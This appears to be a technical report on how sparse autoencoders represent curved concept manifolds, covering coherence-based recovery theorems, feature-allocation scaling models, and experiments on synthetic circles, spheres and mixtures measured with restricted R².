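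For $d = 16$, their general k-means bound falls as $n^{-1/18}$, so halving it takes about 262,000 times as many samples. Their k-flats bound falls as $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees under their assumptions, and actual learning may be faster. But a concept that appears in only a few thousand tokens may provide too few examples to place hundreds of features well, however large the dictionary is.

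## Theory: when a few features hold a whole manifold and when many share it

SAEs with the same low reconstruction error can use different numbers of features for a manifold. For example, three features can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, and so can 24. Which solution an SAE learns depends on the angles between its directions, its encoder, and how useful the same features could be for other concepts. The circle examples, the counterexample below and the estimates for a dictionary in 4,096 dimensions are original calculations, not published results.

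### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues formalise the idea of an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, and they call the model an additive mixture of manifolds. If $A$ is the small set of concepts active on one input, and $y_i$ is a point on the manifold of concept $i$, then

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} y_i, \qquad y_i = c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} g_{ij}(\theta_i)\,u_{ij}$$

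Here $\theta_i$ stands for the intrinsic coordinates of concept $i$, the $u_{ij}$ are $m_i$ perpendicular unit vectors, the $g_{ij}$ are smooth functions, and $c_i$ is a fixed offset. For a circle of weekdays, $\theta_i$ is an angle and the two functions are its cosine and sine. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

Suppose two circles in perpendicular planes are both active. Their sums fill a torus, a doughnut-like surface with $d = 2$ and $m = 4$, but a readable account of the activations would give back two separate circles. An SAE can do this because its features add. If you keep only the features that lie in one plane, the other circle drops out. (A dictionary of example points can't separate the circles this way, because each example fixes a position on both.)

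Older work on subspace clustering assumes that each data point belongs to exactly one subspace, so its methods can group the data points. In the additive model, a data point belongs to several manifolds at once, so methods have to group the features instead. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to make the definitions exact, and they don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

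For a point $x$ on a manifold, let $G_x$ be the set of features active at $x$, and let $G$ be the set of features active anywhere on the manifold. The SAE captures the manifold if $G$ has only about $m$ members, and tiles it if $G$ is much larger than $m$. Bhalla and colleagues call the tiling shattering when the sets $G_x$ at different places are nearly disjoint, and dilution when they overlap heavily but no small group of features accounts for the whole manifold.

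Three of the circle codes from the previous section illustrate these definitions. The last column gives the restricted R², the share of the circle's variance that the code still explains when one keeps only the best three features and their activations.

| Arrangement | Code for the circle | Features in $G$ | Active at one point | Error with all features | Restricted R², three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
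| Capture | 3 directions, 120 degrees apart | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Shattering | 24 directions, only the nearest active | 24 | 1 | 0.0057 | 12% |
| Dilution | 24 directions, all within 90 degrees active | 24 | about 12 | 0 | 23% |

All three codes explain more than 99 percent of the variance, so the usual reconstruction score can't tell them apart.

Under shattering, each feature works like a detector for one stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The number of features depends on the manifold's size and how finely they divide it, so it can grow while $m$ stays the same. Under dilution, several features describe each region at once. Moving 15 degrees around the circle in the last row switches one feature off and another on, while the remaining eleven stay active. Bhalla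 and colleagues consider dilution harder to interpret because the features neither stay together nor divide the manifold into clean parts. They also define the three arrangements statistically, by whether pairs of features tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

These arrangements are not sharply separated. The compact code with features pointing east, north, west and south fits none of the definitions neatly. It reconstructs the circle exactly, but it has twice as many features as the embedding dimension, and its east and west features are never active together.

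### The subspace recovery theorem

A dictionary's mutual coherence is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its directions:

$$\mu = \max_{a \neq b} |v_a \cdot v_b|$$

It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are identical or opposite. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, include low coherence in their formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis, along with sparse codes and a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem specifies how low the coherence has to be. It has four conditions:

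- The manifold lies in an $m$-dimensional flat space.
- The dictionary contains a group $S^*$ of exactly $m$ features whose directions span that space.
- The coherence of the whole dictionary satisfies $\mu < 1/(2m-1)$.
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

Then an idealised sparse decoder that uses the same directions captures the manifold, with an error of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

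For $m = 2$ the bound on coherence is $1/3$, which means that any two directions in the dictionary must be between 70.5 and 109.5 degrees apart. For $m = 4$ the bound is $1/7$, which raises the minimum angle to 81.8 degrees. These bounds are not very demanding in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for many nearly orthogonal directions. Among 32,768 directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair would have a dot product of about 0.09, low enough for $m$ up to 5.

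The "idealised decoder" is orthogonal matching pursuit, which the previous section introduced as a substitute for the trained encoder. At each step it picks the feature whose direction has the largest absolute dot product with the still-unexplained part of $x$, then refits the coefficients.

A short calculation shows where the bound comes from. Write $x$ as a sum over the right group, $x = \sum_{i \in S^*} a_i v_i$, and let $a$ be the largest absolute coefficient. The feature with that coefficient has an absolute dot product with $x$ of at least

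$$a - (m-1)\mu a$$

because each of the other $m-1$ features can cancel at most $\mu a$ of it. A feature outside the group has a dot product of at most $m\mu a$. The algorithm therefore picks a member of the group whenever $1 - (m-1)\mu > m\mu$, which rearranges to $\mu < 1/(2m-1)$. What remains after the refit still lies in the span of $S^*$, so the same argument covers every later step. After at most $m$ steps, nothing remains.

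### Low error alone does not guarantee capture

In that calculation, the SAE's own reconstruction error never appears. If $S^*$ exactly spans the manifold's space, matching pursuit recovers each point exactly, whatever the trained encoder does. The error condition matters for a stronger claim in Bhalla and colleagues' appendix, where the conclusion is that the SAE itself captures the manifold. Their proof compares the SAE's code with the ideal code on $S^*$ and bounds the total activation outside $S^*$ by a constant times

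$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-(2m-1)\mu}$$

Deleting the outside features would then cost little. But this step doesn't hold for every code with a low error.

A counterexample uses two sets of 16 perpendicular unit vectors in a 16-dimensional space, where each vector in one set has a dot product of $+1/4$ or $-1/4$ with each vector in the other. Such sets can be constructed from a Hadamard matrix. Together they form a dictionary of 32 features with a coherence of $1/4$, which is below the bound of $1/3$ for $m = 2$. The manifold is an arc from 0 to 45 degrees in the plane spanned by the first two vectors of the first set, and these two vectors are $S^*$.

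The second set also spans the whole space, so an SAE can reconstruct the arc exactly with those 16 features alone. With the right choice of signs, none of the 16 activations is ever negative, and a ReLU encoder can compute this code without error. All four conditions hold, but the features in $S^*$ stay inactive and contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

The SAE's code is not sparse. At the start of the arc, its activations add up to 4, while a single feature from $S^*$ could reconstruct the same point with an activation of 1. An L1 penalty would therefore favour $S^*$, but a TopK SAE with enough free slots would not.

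The stronger claim holds if the SAE uses at most $m$ active features for each point on the manifold. The SAE's code and the ideal code then differ in at most $2m$ entries, and a coherence below $1/(2m-1)$ ensures that any $2m$ directions are linearly independent. So if the two codes give nearly the same reconstruction, they must be nearly the same. Bhalla and colleagues list a sparsity budget matched to the manifold's dimension in their summary of the theorem, but not in the formal statement.

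### From one manifold to a whole dictionary

The theorem concerns points on one manifold with no other concept active. For a sum of points from several manifolds, the same argument applies with $m$ replaced by the total of their embedding dimensions. Twenty active circles have a total of 40, so the coherence would have to be below $1/79$, or 0.0127. No dictionary of 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions can have a coherence that low. For $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions, a classical result called the Welch bound gives a minimum of

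$$\sqrt{\frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}}$$

which is 0.0146 in this case. The guarantee runs out at a total of 34 dimensions.

Recovery can still succeed beyond 34, because a coherence condition has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of directions. For well-behaved dictionaries, compressed sensing theory allows many more active features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites the standard estimate that recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ takes on the order of $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions. For 64 features out of 32,768, that is about 400 dimensions times an unknown constant factor.

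Trained dictionaries probably fail the coherence condition anyway, because a single pair of nearly parallel directions is enough to violate it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They examined these features in one SAE with 262,000 features and found that each one's neighbour was dead, meaning that it was never active in more than 250 million tokens. Deleting the dead features would not change any reconstruction, but the remaining features still had closer neighbours than random directions would.

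Tiling makes high coherence unavoidable, since it places many directions in one small subspace. Robinson, Vidal and You (2019), in *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery*, studied this situation outside SAEs. In one of their examples, the dictionary consists of photographs of faces, and two photographs of the same face in similar light are enough to push the coherence close to 1. They therefore require only that the algorithm choose features from the correct subspace, not that it recover one particular code.

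One of their conditions guarantees that matching pursuit never picks a feature outside the subspace. Every outside feature must make a larger angle with the subspace than the covering radius, which is the largest angle between any direction in the subspace and the nearest feature in it. A feature also counts as covering the opposite direction. For the circle, the condition is easier to meet when the plane contains more evenly spaced features. With four, all other features must be more than 45 degrees from the plane, but with 24 they only need to be more than 7.5 degrees from it.

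Even if a dictionary meets this condition and represents the correct subspace everywhere, the algorithm can still pick different features at different points, so that the dictionary tiles the manifold instead of capturing it.

### What the trained encoder adds to the problem

An SAE encodes an activation with a linear map followed by a fixed non-linearity, rather than by running matching pursuit. The difference between the best sparse code and the code a trained encoder produces is called the amortisation gap, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that for an SAE it can't be zero in general. They consider sparse codes with at least two active entries, projected into a space with fewer dimensions than the code has entries, under conditions where an ideal algorithm could recover every code. An SAE's encoder cannot recover them all, because its values before the non-linearity have only as many independent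 dimensions as the activation, which is too few to produce every code.

Encoders with an extra hidden layer, and methods that optimise the code separately for each input, inferred the codes substantially more accurately than the standard encoder, with little extra computation. The comparison used synthetic data with 16 possible entries, 8 dimensions and 3 active entries at a time.

The proof covers all sparse codes at once, so an encoder can still be exact on a particular curve. The encoder for the four-feature circle code is exact, for example, because it never has to handle an input where east and west are both active. But even if a dictionary contains a suitable group of features, the trained encoder may not use it.

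### Activations that cannot be negative

Matching pursuit also differs from an SAE in allowing negative coefficients. With the directions east and north, it reconstructs the point at 200 degrees as $-0.94$ times east plus $-0.34$ times north. Bhalla and colleagues do not analyze how this difference affects the theorem, so that argument is original to this report.

As noted earlier, an SAE needs at least three directions to reconstruct a circle centred on $b$. Among any three directions in a plane, two lie along lines at most 60 degrees apart, so the coherence is at least 0.5, which is above the bound of $1/3$ for $m = 2$. The four-feature code has a coherence of 1, the highest possible value, because east and west are opposite directions with a dot product of $-1$.

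The same conflict arises in every higher dimension. Surrounding $b$ in $m$ dimensions takes at least $m+1$ directions, and their coherence is at least $1/m$, which exceeds the condition's limit of $1/(2m-1)$ for every $m \geq 2$. So if a manifold surrounds $b$ and the SAE reconstructs it with features from the manifold's subspace, the coherence condition fails however good the reconstruction is.

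Bhalla and colleagues' proof runs into this problem by absorbing the manifold's offset into the bias and working with centred points, which surround $b$ by construction. But an SAE has only one bias for all inputs, so it can't centre every concept separately.

Place the centre of a unit circle at a distance $h$ from $b$, at right angles to the circle's plane. The offset might represent the fact that the text mentions a day at all, while the position on the circle represents which day. The circle and its offset together span three dimensions, so the bound is now $1/5$. When $h = \sqrt{2}$, three perpendicular features reconstruct the circle exactly with the activations

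$$z_i = 0.816\,\big(1 + \cos(t - \theta_i)\big)$$

where the angles $\theta_i$ are 120 degrees apart. These activations are never negative, a ReLU encoder can compute them, and the coherence of the group is zero. For any $h$ greater than 1 there are three suitable features with a coherence below $1/5$.

So the theorem can apply to curved concepts in an SAE if the manifold lies far enough to one side of $b$.

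### Whether training produces a compact group

The theorem assumes that $S^*$ is in the dictionary, but training may not put it there. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats an SAE as a compression scheme, in which the number of active features is the length of the message and the mean squared error is the loss of quality. It adds a third quantity, polysemanticity, the degree to which single features respond to several unrelated concepts. According to Mencattini and colleagues' summary of the result, the dictionary with the lowest error at a fixed sparsity budget can be one with polysemantic features, so fragments of a concept may reconstruct the data better than the concept itself.

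The loss doesn't reward consistency between neighbouring points either. Mencattini and colleagues study vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. They prove that shuffling an image's patches, along with their codes, doesn't change the SAE's loss, because the loss is a sum of separate terms for each patch. The same is true of tokens in a language model. Using the same features for Tuesday and Wednesday can therefore lower the loss only indirectly, by leaving more of the dictionary free for other concepts.

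### How an SAE divides its features among concepts

Michaud and colleagues turned this competition for features into a model. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which concept $i$ is active, $n_i$ the number of features that the SAE uses for it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains on that concept, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and lies in that concept's subspace, and that the subspaces of different concepts are perpendicular. Then the total loss splits into separate terms:

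$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Training reduces to choosing the numbers $n_i$ that make this sum as small as possible.

If every concept is either present or absent, one feature per concept is enough. The best SAE with $N$ features then represents the $N$ most common concepts, with one feature each. If the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

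A manifold can absorb more than one feature, because each additional tile may reduce the loss a little. Suppose that $L_i(n)$ falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for every concept. At the best allocation, moving a feature from one concept to another brings no improvement, so the marginal gain, which is proportional to $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must be equal for all concepts. It follows that

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

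The SAE stops where $n_i$ falls to about one, and it has no feature for any rarer concept. If $\beta > \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of concepts with at least one feature still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges. The commonest concepts then keep a fixed share of the features however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of concepts discovered grows only as

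$$N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 0.73, so the number of discovered concepts grows about 5.4 times with ten times as many features and about 158 times with a thousand times as many. In a very large dictionary with these values, the most common concept takes up about 30 percent of all features, and the ten most common take up about 65 percent. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ in this regime, so a tenfold increase in $N$ reduces it by only 21 percent.

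Michaud and colleagues also ran a numerical simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and all others were either present or absent, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only about 3 million concepts. Nearly all the rest, about 97 million features, went to the manifold. As a check, setting the marginal gains equal with $\beta = 0.1$ gives 3.3 million concepts.

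This happens because rare concepts contribute very little to an average loss. With these frequencies, the concepts ranked between 3.3 million and 100 million make up about 0.03 percent of all concept occurrences. An SAE can therefore miss 97 percent of the concepts it had room for with almost no increase in its training loss.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. One is that different concepts occupy orthogonal subspaces. A model like Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, has room for at most 4,096 such subspaces, so the assumption fails if the model represents millions of concepts in superposition. Another is that each feature serves a single concept, which isn't always true of real features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept the assumptions for convenience.

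### How slowly the loss on a manifold falls

Michaud and colleagues adapted their model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), in which a neural network divides its capacity among separate clusters of data. In Brill's account, the error on a cluster of intrinsic dimension $d$ falls as $n^{-c/d}$, where $c$ is at least 2 if the network approximates with constant pieces and at least 4 if it uses flat pieces. The covering argument for SAEs gives the same exponents. If they carry over and $\alpha = 0.5$, a manifold absorbs features in this way only if its intrinsic dimension is above 4 when single directions cover it, or above 8 when tangent patches do.

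A circle is therefore unlikely to cause trouble. With two active features and an ideal encoder, adding directions reduces only the L1 penalty, and the part they can still remove falls roughly as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is about 2. In toy experiments with points on the surface of a sphere in 6 to 8 dimensions, however, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05.

The value of $\alpha$ in real language models is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues base one estimate on how quickly feature frequencies decline in two Gemma Scope SAEs. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, and the measured slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. The slopes are probably not a good measure of $\alpha$ anyway,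 because if an SAE splits a common concept among many features, each feature is active less often than the concept is, which distorts the curve.

Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the exponents that describe how language models improve as they grow. With either of two published values, 0.07 and 0.34, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would fall in the harmful regime. Having ten times as many features would multiply the number of concepts discovered by 9.6 if the exponent is 0.07, but by only 6.1 if it is 0.34.

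Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, but one of their experiments gives good reason to doubt it. When they varied the intensity of a toy concept, so that the points no longer lay at a fixed distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra features at about two per dimension, enough for one in the positive direction and one in the negative.

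## Controlled experiments on artificial manifolds

Nobody knows the true shape of a concept inside a language model, so when an SAE spreads the concept over many features, it is hard to tell whether the SAE or the concept is responsible. Artificial data remove this difficulty because researchers choose a formula for the manifold, train an SAE on points from it, and compare the result with the formula. Michaud and colleagues varied the dictionary size, Zaher and colleagues varied both the dictionary size and the manifold's shape, and Bhalla and colleagues varied the sparsity budget. The loss limits, variance shares and scores for hand-built codes below are this report's own calculations, not published results.

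### More features on a circle or a sphere

Michaud and colleagues first trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a unit circle, with no other concept in the data. For SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features, they plotted the reconstruction, the decoder directions and the arc on which each feature was active. The larger SAEs divided the circle more finely, with closely spaced decoder directions, and had slightly lower total loss. The loss levelled off only after the SAEs used dozens of features to represent the circle.

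The gain was slight because an SAE can't remove most of this loss. If the activations add up to $s$, the reconstruction has a length of at most $s$, so for a point of length 1 the loss is at least

$$(1-s)^2 + \lambda s$$

This is smallest at $s = 1 - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, no dictionary can achieve a loss below 0.0975. Four features along the positive and negative axes already reach 0.122, so even an unlimited number of features would reduce the loss on the circle by only 20 percent.

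Michaud and colleagues next trained sparse autoencoders on the surfaces of unit spheres in more dimensions, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The loss fell gradually as the dictionary grew, and on the higher-dimensional spheres it was still falling at 10,000 features. The allocation model's exponent, $\beta \approx 0.05$, is the slope they measured between 100 and 10,000 features on spheres of dimension 6 to 8. At this slope, a hundredfold increase in dictionary size reduces the loss by about 21 percent.

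That slope describes the total loss, including the part that no feature can remove. But the allocation model depends only on the removable part, because it compares how much one more feature would reduce the loss on each concept. Suppose, using invented figures, that the total loss fell from 0.14 at 100 features to 0.11 at 10,000, and that 0.0975 of it could not be removed. The total loss would have a slope of 0.05, but the removable part would fall from 0.0425 to 0.0125, a slope of 0.27. So 0.05 is probably too low a value for $\beta$, and using it overstates how many features a sphere would attract. A $\beta$ of 0.27 would still be in the harmful regime if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but the number of discovered concepts would grow as $N^{0.85}$ instead of $N^{0.70}$.

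### Why a varying radius stops the tiling

Michaud and colleagues then replaced the sphere with a thick shell by letting the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2. A point's direction still represents the concept's value, and its distance now represents the concept's intensity. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension (four for a circle), probably one positive and one negative for each axis. It also levelled off at about this number for JumpReLU SAEs with a different sparsity penalty.

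The likely explanation is that each ReLU feature in the encoder has a fixed threshold, and the feature is active only where the dot product of $x$ with its encoder direction exceeds it. Consider a feature that is active within 45 degrees of its direction on the unit circle, which requires a threshold of 0.71. At radius 0.5 no dot product is that large, so the feature is never active. At radius 2 it is active within 69 degrees. Tiles that fit together at one radius therefore leave gaps at smaller radii and overlap too much at larger ones.

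A feature is active over the same range of angles at every radius only if its threshold is zero, and it is then active on half of the circle. By the theory for the circle, the mean sum of activations of such features, evenly spaced, is the same however many there are, so adding features reduces neither the error nor the penalty. JumpReLU also uses fixed thresholds, so it has the same problem.

TopK SAEs might behave differently. They keep the features with the largest values, and if the encoder has no offsets, doubling the length of $x$ doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged. A TopK SAE that keeps only a few features could therefore tile a shell as easily as a sphere. Michaud and colleagues report results only for ReLU and JumpReLU, so it is unclear whether their reassuring result extends to TopK.

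The result addresses the concern that common manifolds will absorb most of a large dictionary. If the radius varies, a circle of weekdays needs only four features, leaving the rest of the dictionary for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic because Engels and colleagues had seen it in language models. Michaud and colleagues call this "probably the strongest argument" against the concern.

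Neither experiment included a second concept that could have used the features. The sphere result therefore shows that a manifold can absorb thousands of features when they have no other use, but not that it would take them from other concepts. This limitation matters less for the shell result, because if extra features bring no benefit on a shell when no other concept could use them, they should bring none when other concepts compete for them.

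These shapes don't include manifolds with few intrinsic dimensions that ripple through many embedding dimensions. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how an SAE would treat one. At two features per embedding dimension, such a manifold could need many features, and the sparsity budget might not allow enough of them to be active at once.

### Separating dimension from curvature

Zaher and colleagues studied rippling manifolds of this kind. In a real language model, intrinsic dimension and curvature vary together from layer to layer, so it is hard to tell which of them makes reconstruction difficult. They therefore generated 150 manifolds for which they could choose the two independently. Each point comes from a vector $q$ of $d$ numbers drawn evenly from between $-1$ and $1$:

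$$x(q) = Uq + \frac{a}{\sqrt{256}} \sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot q + \phi_j)$$

The first term places $q$ in a flat $d$-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space. The second adds 256 waves, each pushing the point along its own random direction $v_j$. The random $w_j$ and $\phi_j$ set the direction, frequency and starting position of each wave. The amplitude $a$ controls how far the manifold bends, and the manifold is flat when $a$ is zero.

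They drew $d$ from the whole numbers between 4 and 16 and $a$ from about 0.3 to 5, and set $a$ to zero for 13 of the manifolds as flat controls. For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with $K = 32$ at five dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096. Every training step used 2,048 new points per manifold, so a shortage of data can't explain the errors. Training at each dictionary size ended when every manifold's error on new points had either fallen below 0.001 or stopped improving by more than 1 percent over four checks, with a limit of 20,000 steps.

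Each manifold has two summary numbers, the width exponent $\omega$ and the error remaining at 4,096 features. The exponent is the power at which the error falls as the dictionary grows, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the five results on logarithmic axes. The error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of $x$.

Zaher and colleagues then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in these numbers each property explains. They included only the 113 curved manifolds with $d$ of at least 7. A budget of 32 covers all the tangent and bending directions up to $d = 6$, which has $6 + 21 = 27$ of them, but $d = 7$ has 35.

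| Share of variation explained | Width exponent $\omega$ | Error at $N = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature amplitude alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The covering argument predicts this pattern, since dimension sets the exponent and curvature sets only the constant. The two shares in each column nearly add up to the joint share, as they should when the two properties vary independently. The regression leaves about a quarter of the variation in the final error unexplained, probably in part because it adds the effects of curvature and dimension, whereas the covering formula multiplies them.

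A high intrinsic dimension $d$ makes reconstruction harder only when the manifold is also curved. The flat controls had errors below 0.00002, while the least curved of the other manifolds, with $a$ below 0.4, had errors between 0.0006 and 0.004. A flat manifold with $d = 16$ needs at most 32 features, with no more than 16 active at once, so it fits within the smallest dictionary and the budget of 32 active features.

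Increasing the amplitude $a$ makes the manifold curve more sharply, but it also moves variance from the flat term to the waves. At $d = 7$, the waves contribute about 2 percent of the variance for the smallest $a$ and about 80 percent for the largest. At $d = 16$, they contribute about 1 percent and 70 percent. An SAE that reconstructed only the flat term would therefore have a much higher error on the manifolds with large $a$, however gently they curved. Some of the link between curvature and final error is probably due to this shift in variance.

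Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 features as a stand-in for a loss floor and say it is not the limit for an infinite dictionary. The experiment couldn't have detected such a limit. If the squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$, a 16-fold increase in dictionary size reduces it to about a fifth for $d = 7$ but only to a half for $d = 16$, and a decline that slow is hard to tell from a floor.

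Each SAE also had a generous number of active features, since it could use all 32 for a single manifold. The experiment can show how dimension and curvature affect error when a manifold is alone, but not how an SAE divides its active features among several manifolds.

### Mixtures of 48 manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on such mixtures. They used eight types of manifold, with six versions of each, and placed each version in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space.

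| Type | Intrinsic dimension $d$ | Embedding dimension $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 |

Each data point is the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers centred every manifold and scaled it to the same average size, since otherwise the Swiss rolls would have dominated the loss and the SAE might have ignored the smallest circles. The six circles differed only in radius, so rescaling makes them identical in shape, and the same is true of the spheres, disks and segments. The 48 manifolds therefore have at most 28 different shapes.

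They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these mixtures, using sparsity budgets of 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25. A dictionary of this size is more than large enough for compact groups. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, so 252 features would be enough to give every axis a positive and a negative feature.

That total is also slightly less than the 128 dimensions of the space, so by the paper's definition the data are not in superposition. The random subspaces still overlap, so the manifolds interfere with one another, but a language model may pack its concepts far more tightly.

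### Measuring capture with restricted R²

The main test is whether a few features can reconstruct one manifold's contribution to a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues calculate the restricted R² in five steps:

1. Run the SAE on a million new mixtures and record the activations.
2. Choose a manifold and keep the mixtures that contain it, about one in twelve. For each one, look up the exact vector $y$ that the manifold contributed.
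3. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in $y$. Subtract that part from every $y$, find the best direction for the remainder, and continue until there are $n$ directions.
4. Set the activations of all other features to zero and decode, which gives a partial reconstruction $\hat{y}^{(n)}$.
5. Compare it with the true contribution, where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of $y$:

$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum \|y - \hat{y}^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

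They repeat this for values of $n$ from two below the embedding dimension to two above it, with a minimum of one. A value near 1 at $n = m$ would indicate that the SAE has captured the manifold. Because they know each $y$ exactly, an SAE can't score well by reconstructing the other three manifolds in the mixture.

But a score near 1 at $n = m$ is impossible on these data, because the activations TopK keeps are in practice never negative and the manifolds surround the centre of the space. On a circle, no pair of features can score above 0.75. A code with four features along the axes reconstructs the circle exactly but scores only 0.50 with two of them, because those two cover only one side of each axis.

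Allowing more features doesn't necessarily fix this. After step 3 chooses a feature pointing east, it subtracts all the east–west variation from $y$, so the west feature can't account for any of what remains. The procedure may then pick an irrelevant feature even though the reconstruction needs the west feature. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a compact group that contains opposite directions. Michaud and colleagues think their SAEs learned such directions on shells.

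### Support size and receptive-field spread

Two further measures describe how an SAE divides a manifold among its features. One is the support size, the number of features active on at least 10 percent of the manifold's points. Before counting, Bhalla and colleagues discard the weakest tenth of each feature's non-zero activations. They also require a feature to be active on at least 30 points.

The 10 percent threshold helps exclude features that belong to other manifolds. In a mixture that contains one particular circle, each of the other 47 manifolds has a 6.4 percent chance of being present, so a feature that responds to only one of them stays below the threshold. But it also excludes features that each cover only a small part of the circle. If 24 features divide a circle evenly and only one is active at a time, each is active on about 4 percent of the points, so the support size is zero.

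The receptive-field spread measures how much of the manifold a typical feature covers. Each feature in the support has a mean distance between pairs of points where it is active. The spread is the median of these means across features, divided by the mean distance between pairs of points on the whole manifold. A value near 0 means that a typical feature responds to a small region, and a value near 1 means that it responds everywhere.

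The table applies these measures to five codes for a circle, without trimming weak activations. Trimming would change the spread slightly.

| Code for the circle | Support size | Spread | Restricted R², two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, all active | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 directions, two active | 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 directions, only the nearest active | 4 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 24 directions, only the nearest active | 0 | undefined | 0.08 |
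| 24 directions, half of them active | 24 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The spread can't distinguish the exact four-feature code from the diluted code with 24 features, but the support size can. The restricted R² easily separates codes that use few features from codes that use many. It is much worse at distinguishing a few features that work together from a few that take turns, since four features that take turns score 0.41, higher than the exact three-feature code.

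### From too few active features to too many

Bhalla and colleagues found that as $K$ grew, the SAEs moved from shattering to capture to dilution. They tracked this change using support size and spread, averaged over all eight types. They describe the growth in $K$ as "increasing sparsity", although a larger $K$ makes the code less sparse.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, referring to how much different points share the same features. As $K$ increased, however, compact capture appeared between the other two.

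The change at high $K$ occurs because the SAE has more active features than it needs. The eight types have an average embedding dimension of 2.625, so four active manifolds need about 10.5 dimensions on average. $K = 25$ is more than twice that, and TopK doesn't penalise the use of the extra features. The dictionary has 512 features, easily enough to fill the remaining places with redundant ones, which may still reduce the error a little.

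The result at low $K$ is less clear. With $K = 3$ there are fewer active features than manifolds, so the SAE must either ignore one of the four manifolds or use a feature that represents a combination of them. Bhalla and colleagues call the low-$K$ result shattering, but they also say the features are "broadly shared", which doesn't fit their comparison with place cells, since each place cell responds to one small region. "Shattering" in this experiment may therefore include single features that mix several manifolds, as well as features that divide one manifold cleanly into tiles.

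The best $K$ is also uncertain, because two figures in the paper suggest different values. In one, the restricted R² peaks near $K = 4$. In the other, which measures which features tend to activate together or exclude each other, features group most clearly by manifold at $K$ of about 8 to 16 and only weakly at low $K$. The evidence that R² declines below $K = 4$ comes from a single setting, $K = 3$, the only smaller budget tested.

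Counting dimensions supports the higher range. A mixture of four manifolds needs between 4 dimensions (four line segments) and 16 (four tori). With a positive and a negative feature for each axis, a typical point needs as many active features as dimensions. Compact groups therefore need a budget of at least about 10 active features to reconstruct an average mixture exactly. At $K = 4$, the SAE has one active feature per manifold, so it can follow a circle or a sphere only by tiling it.

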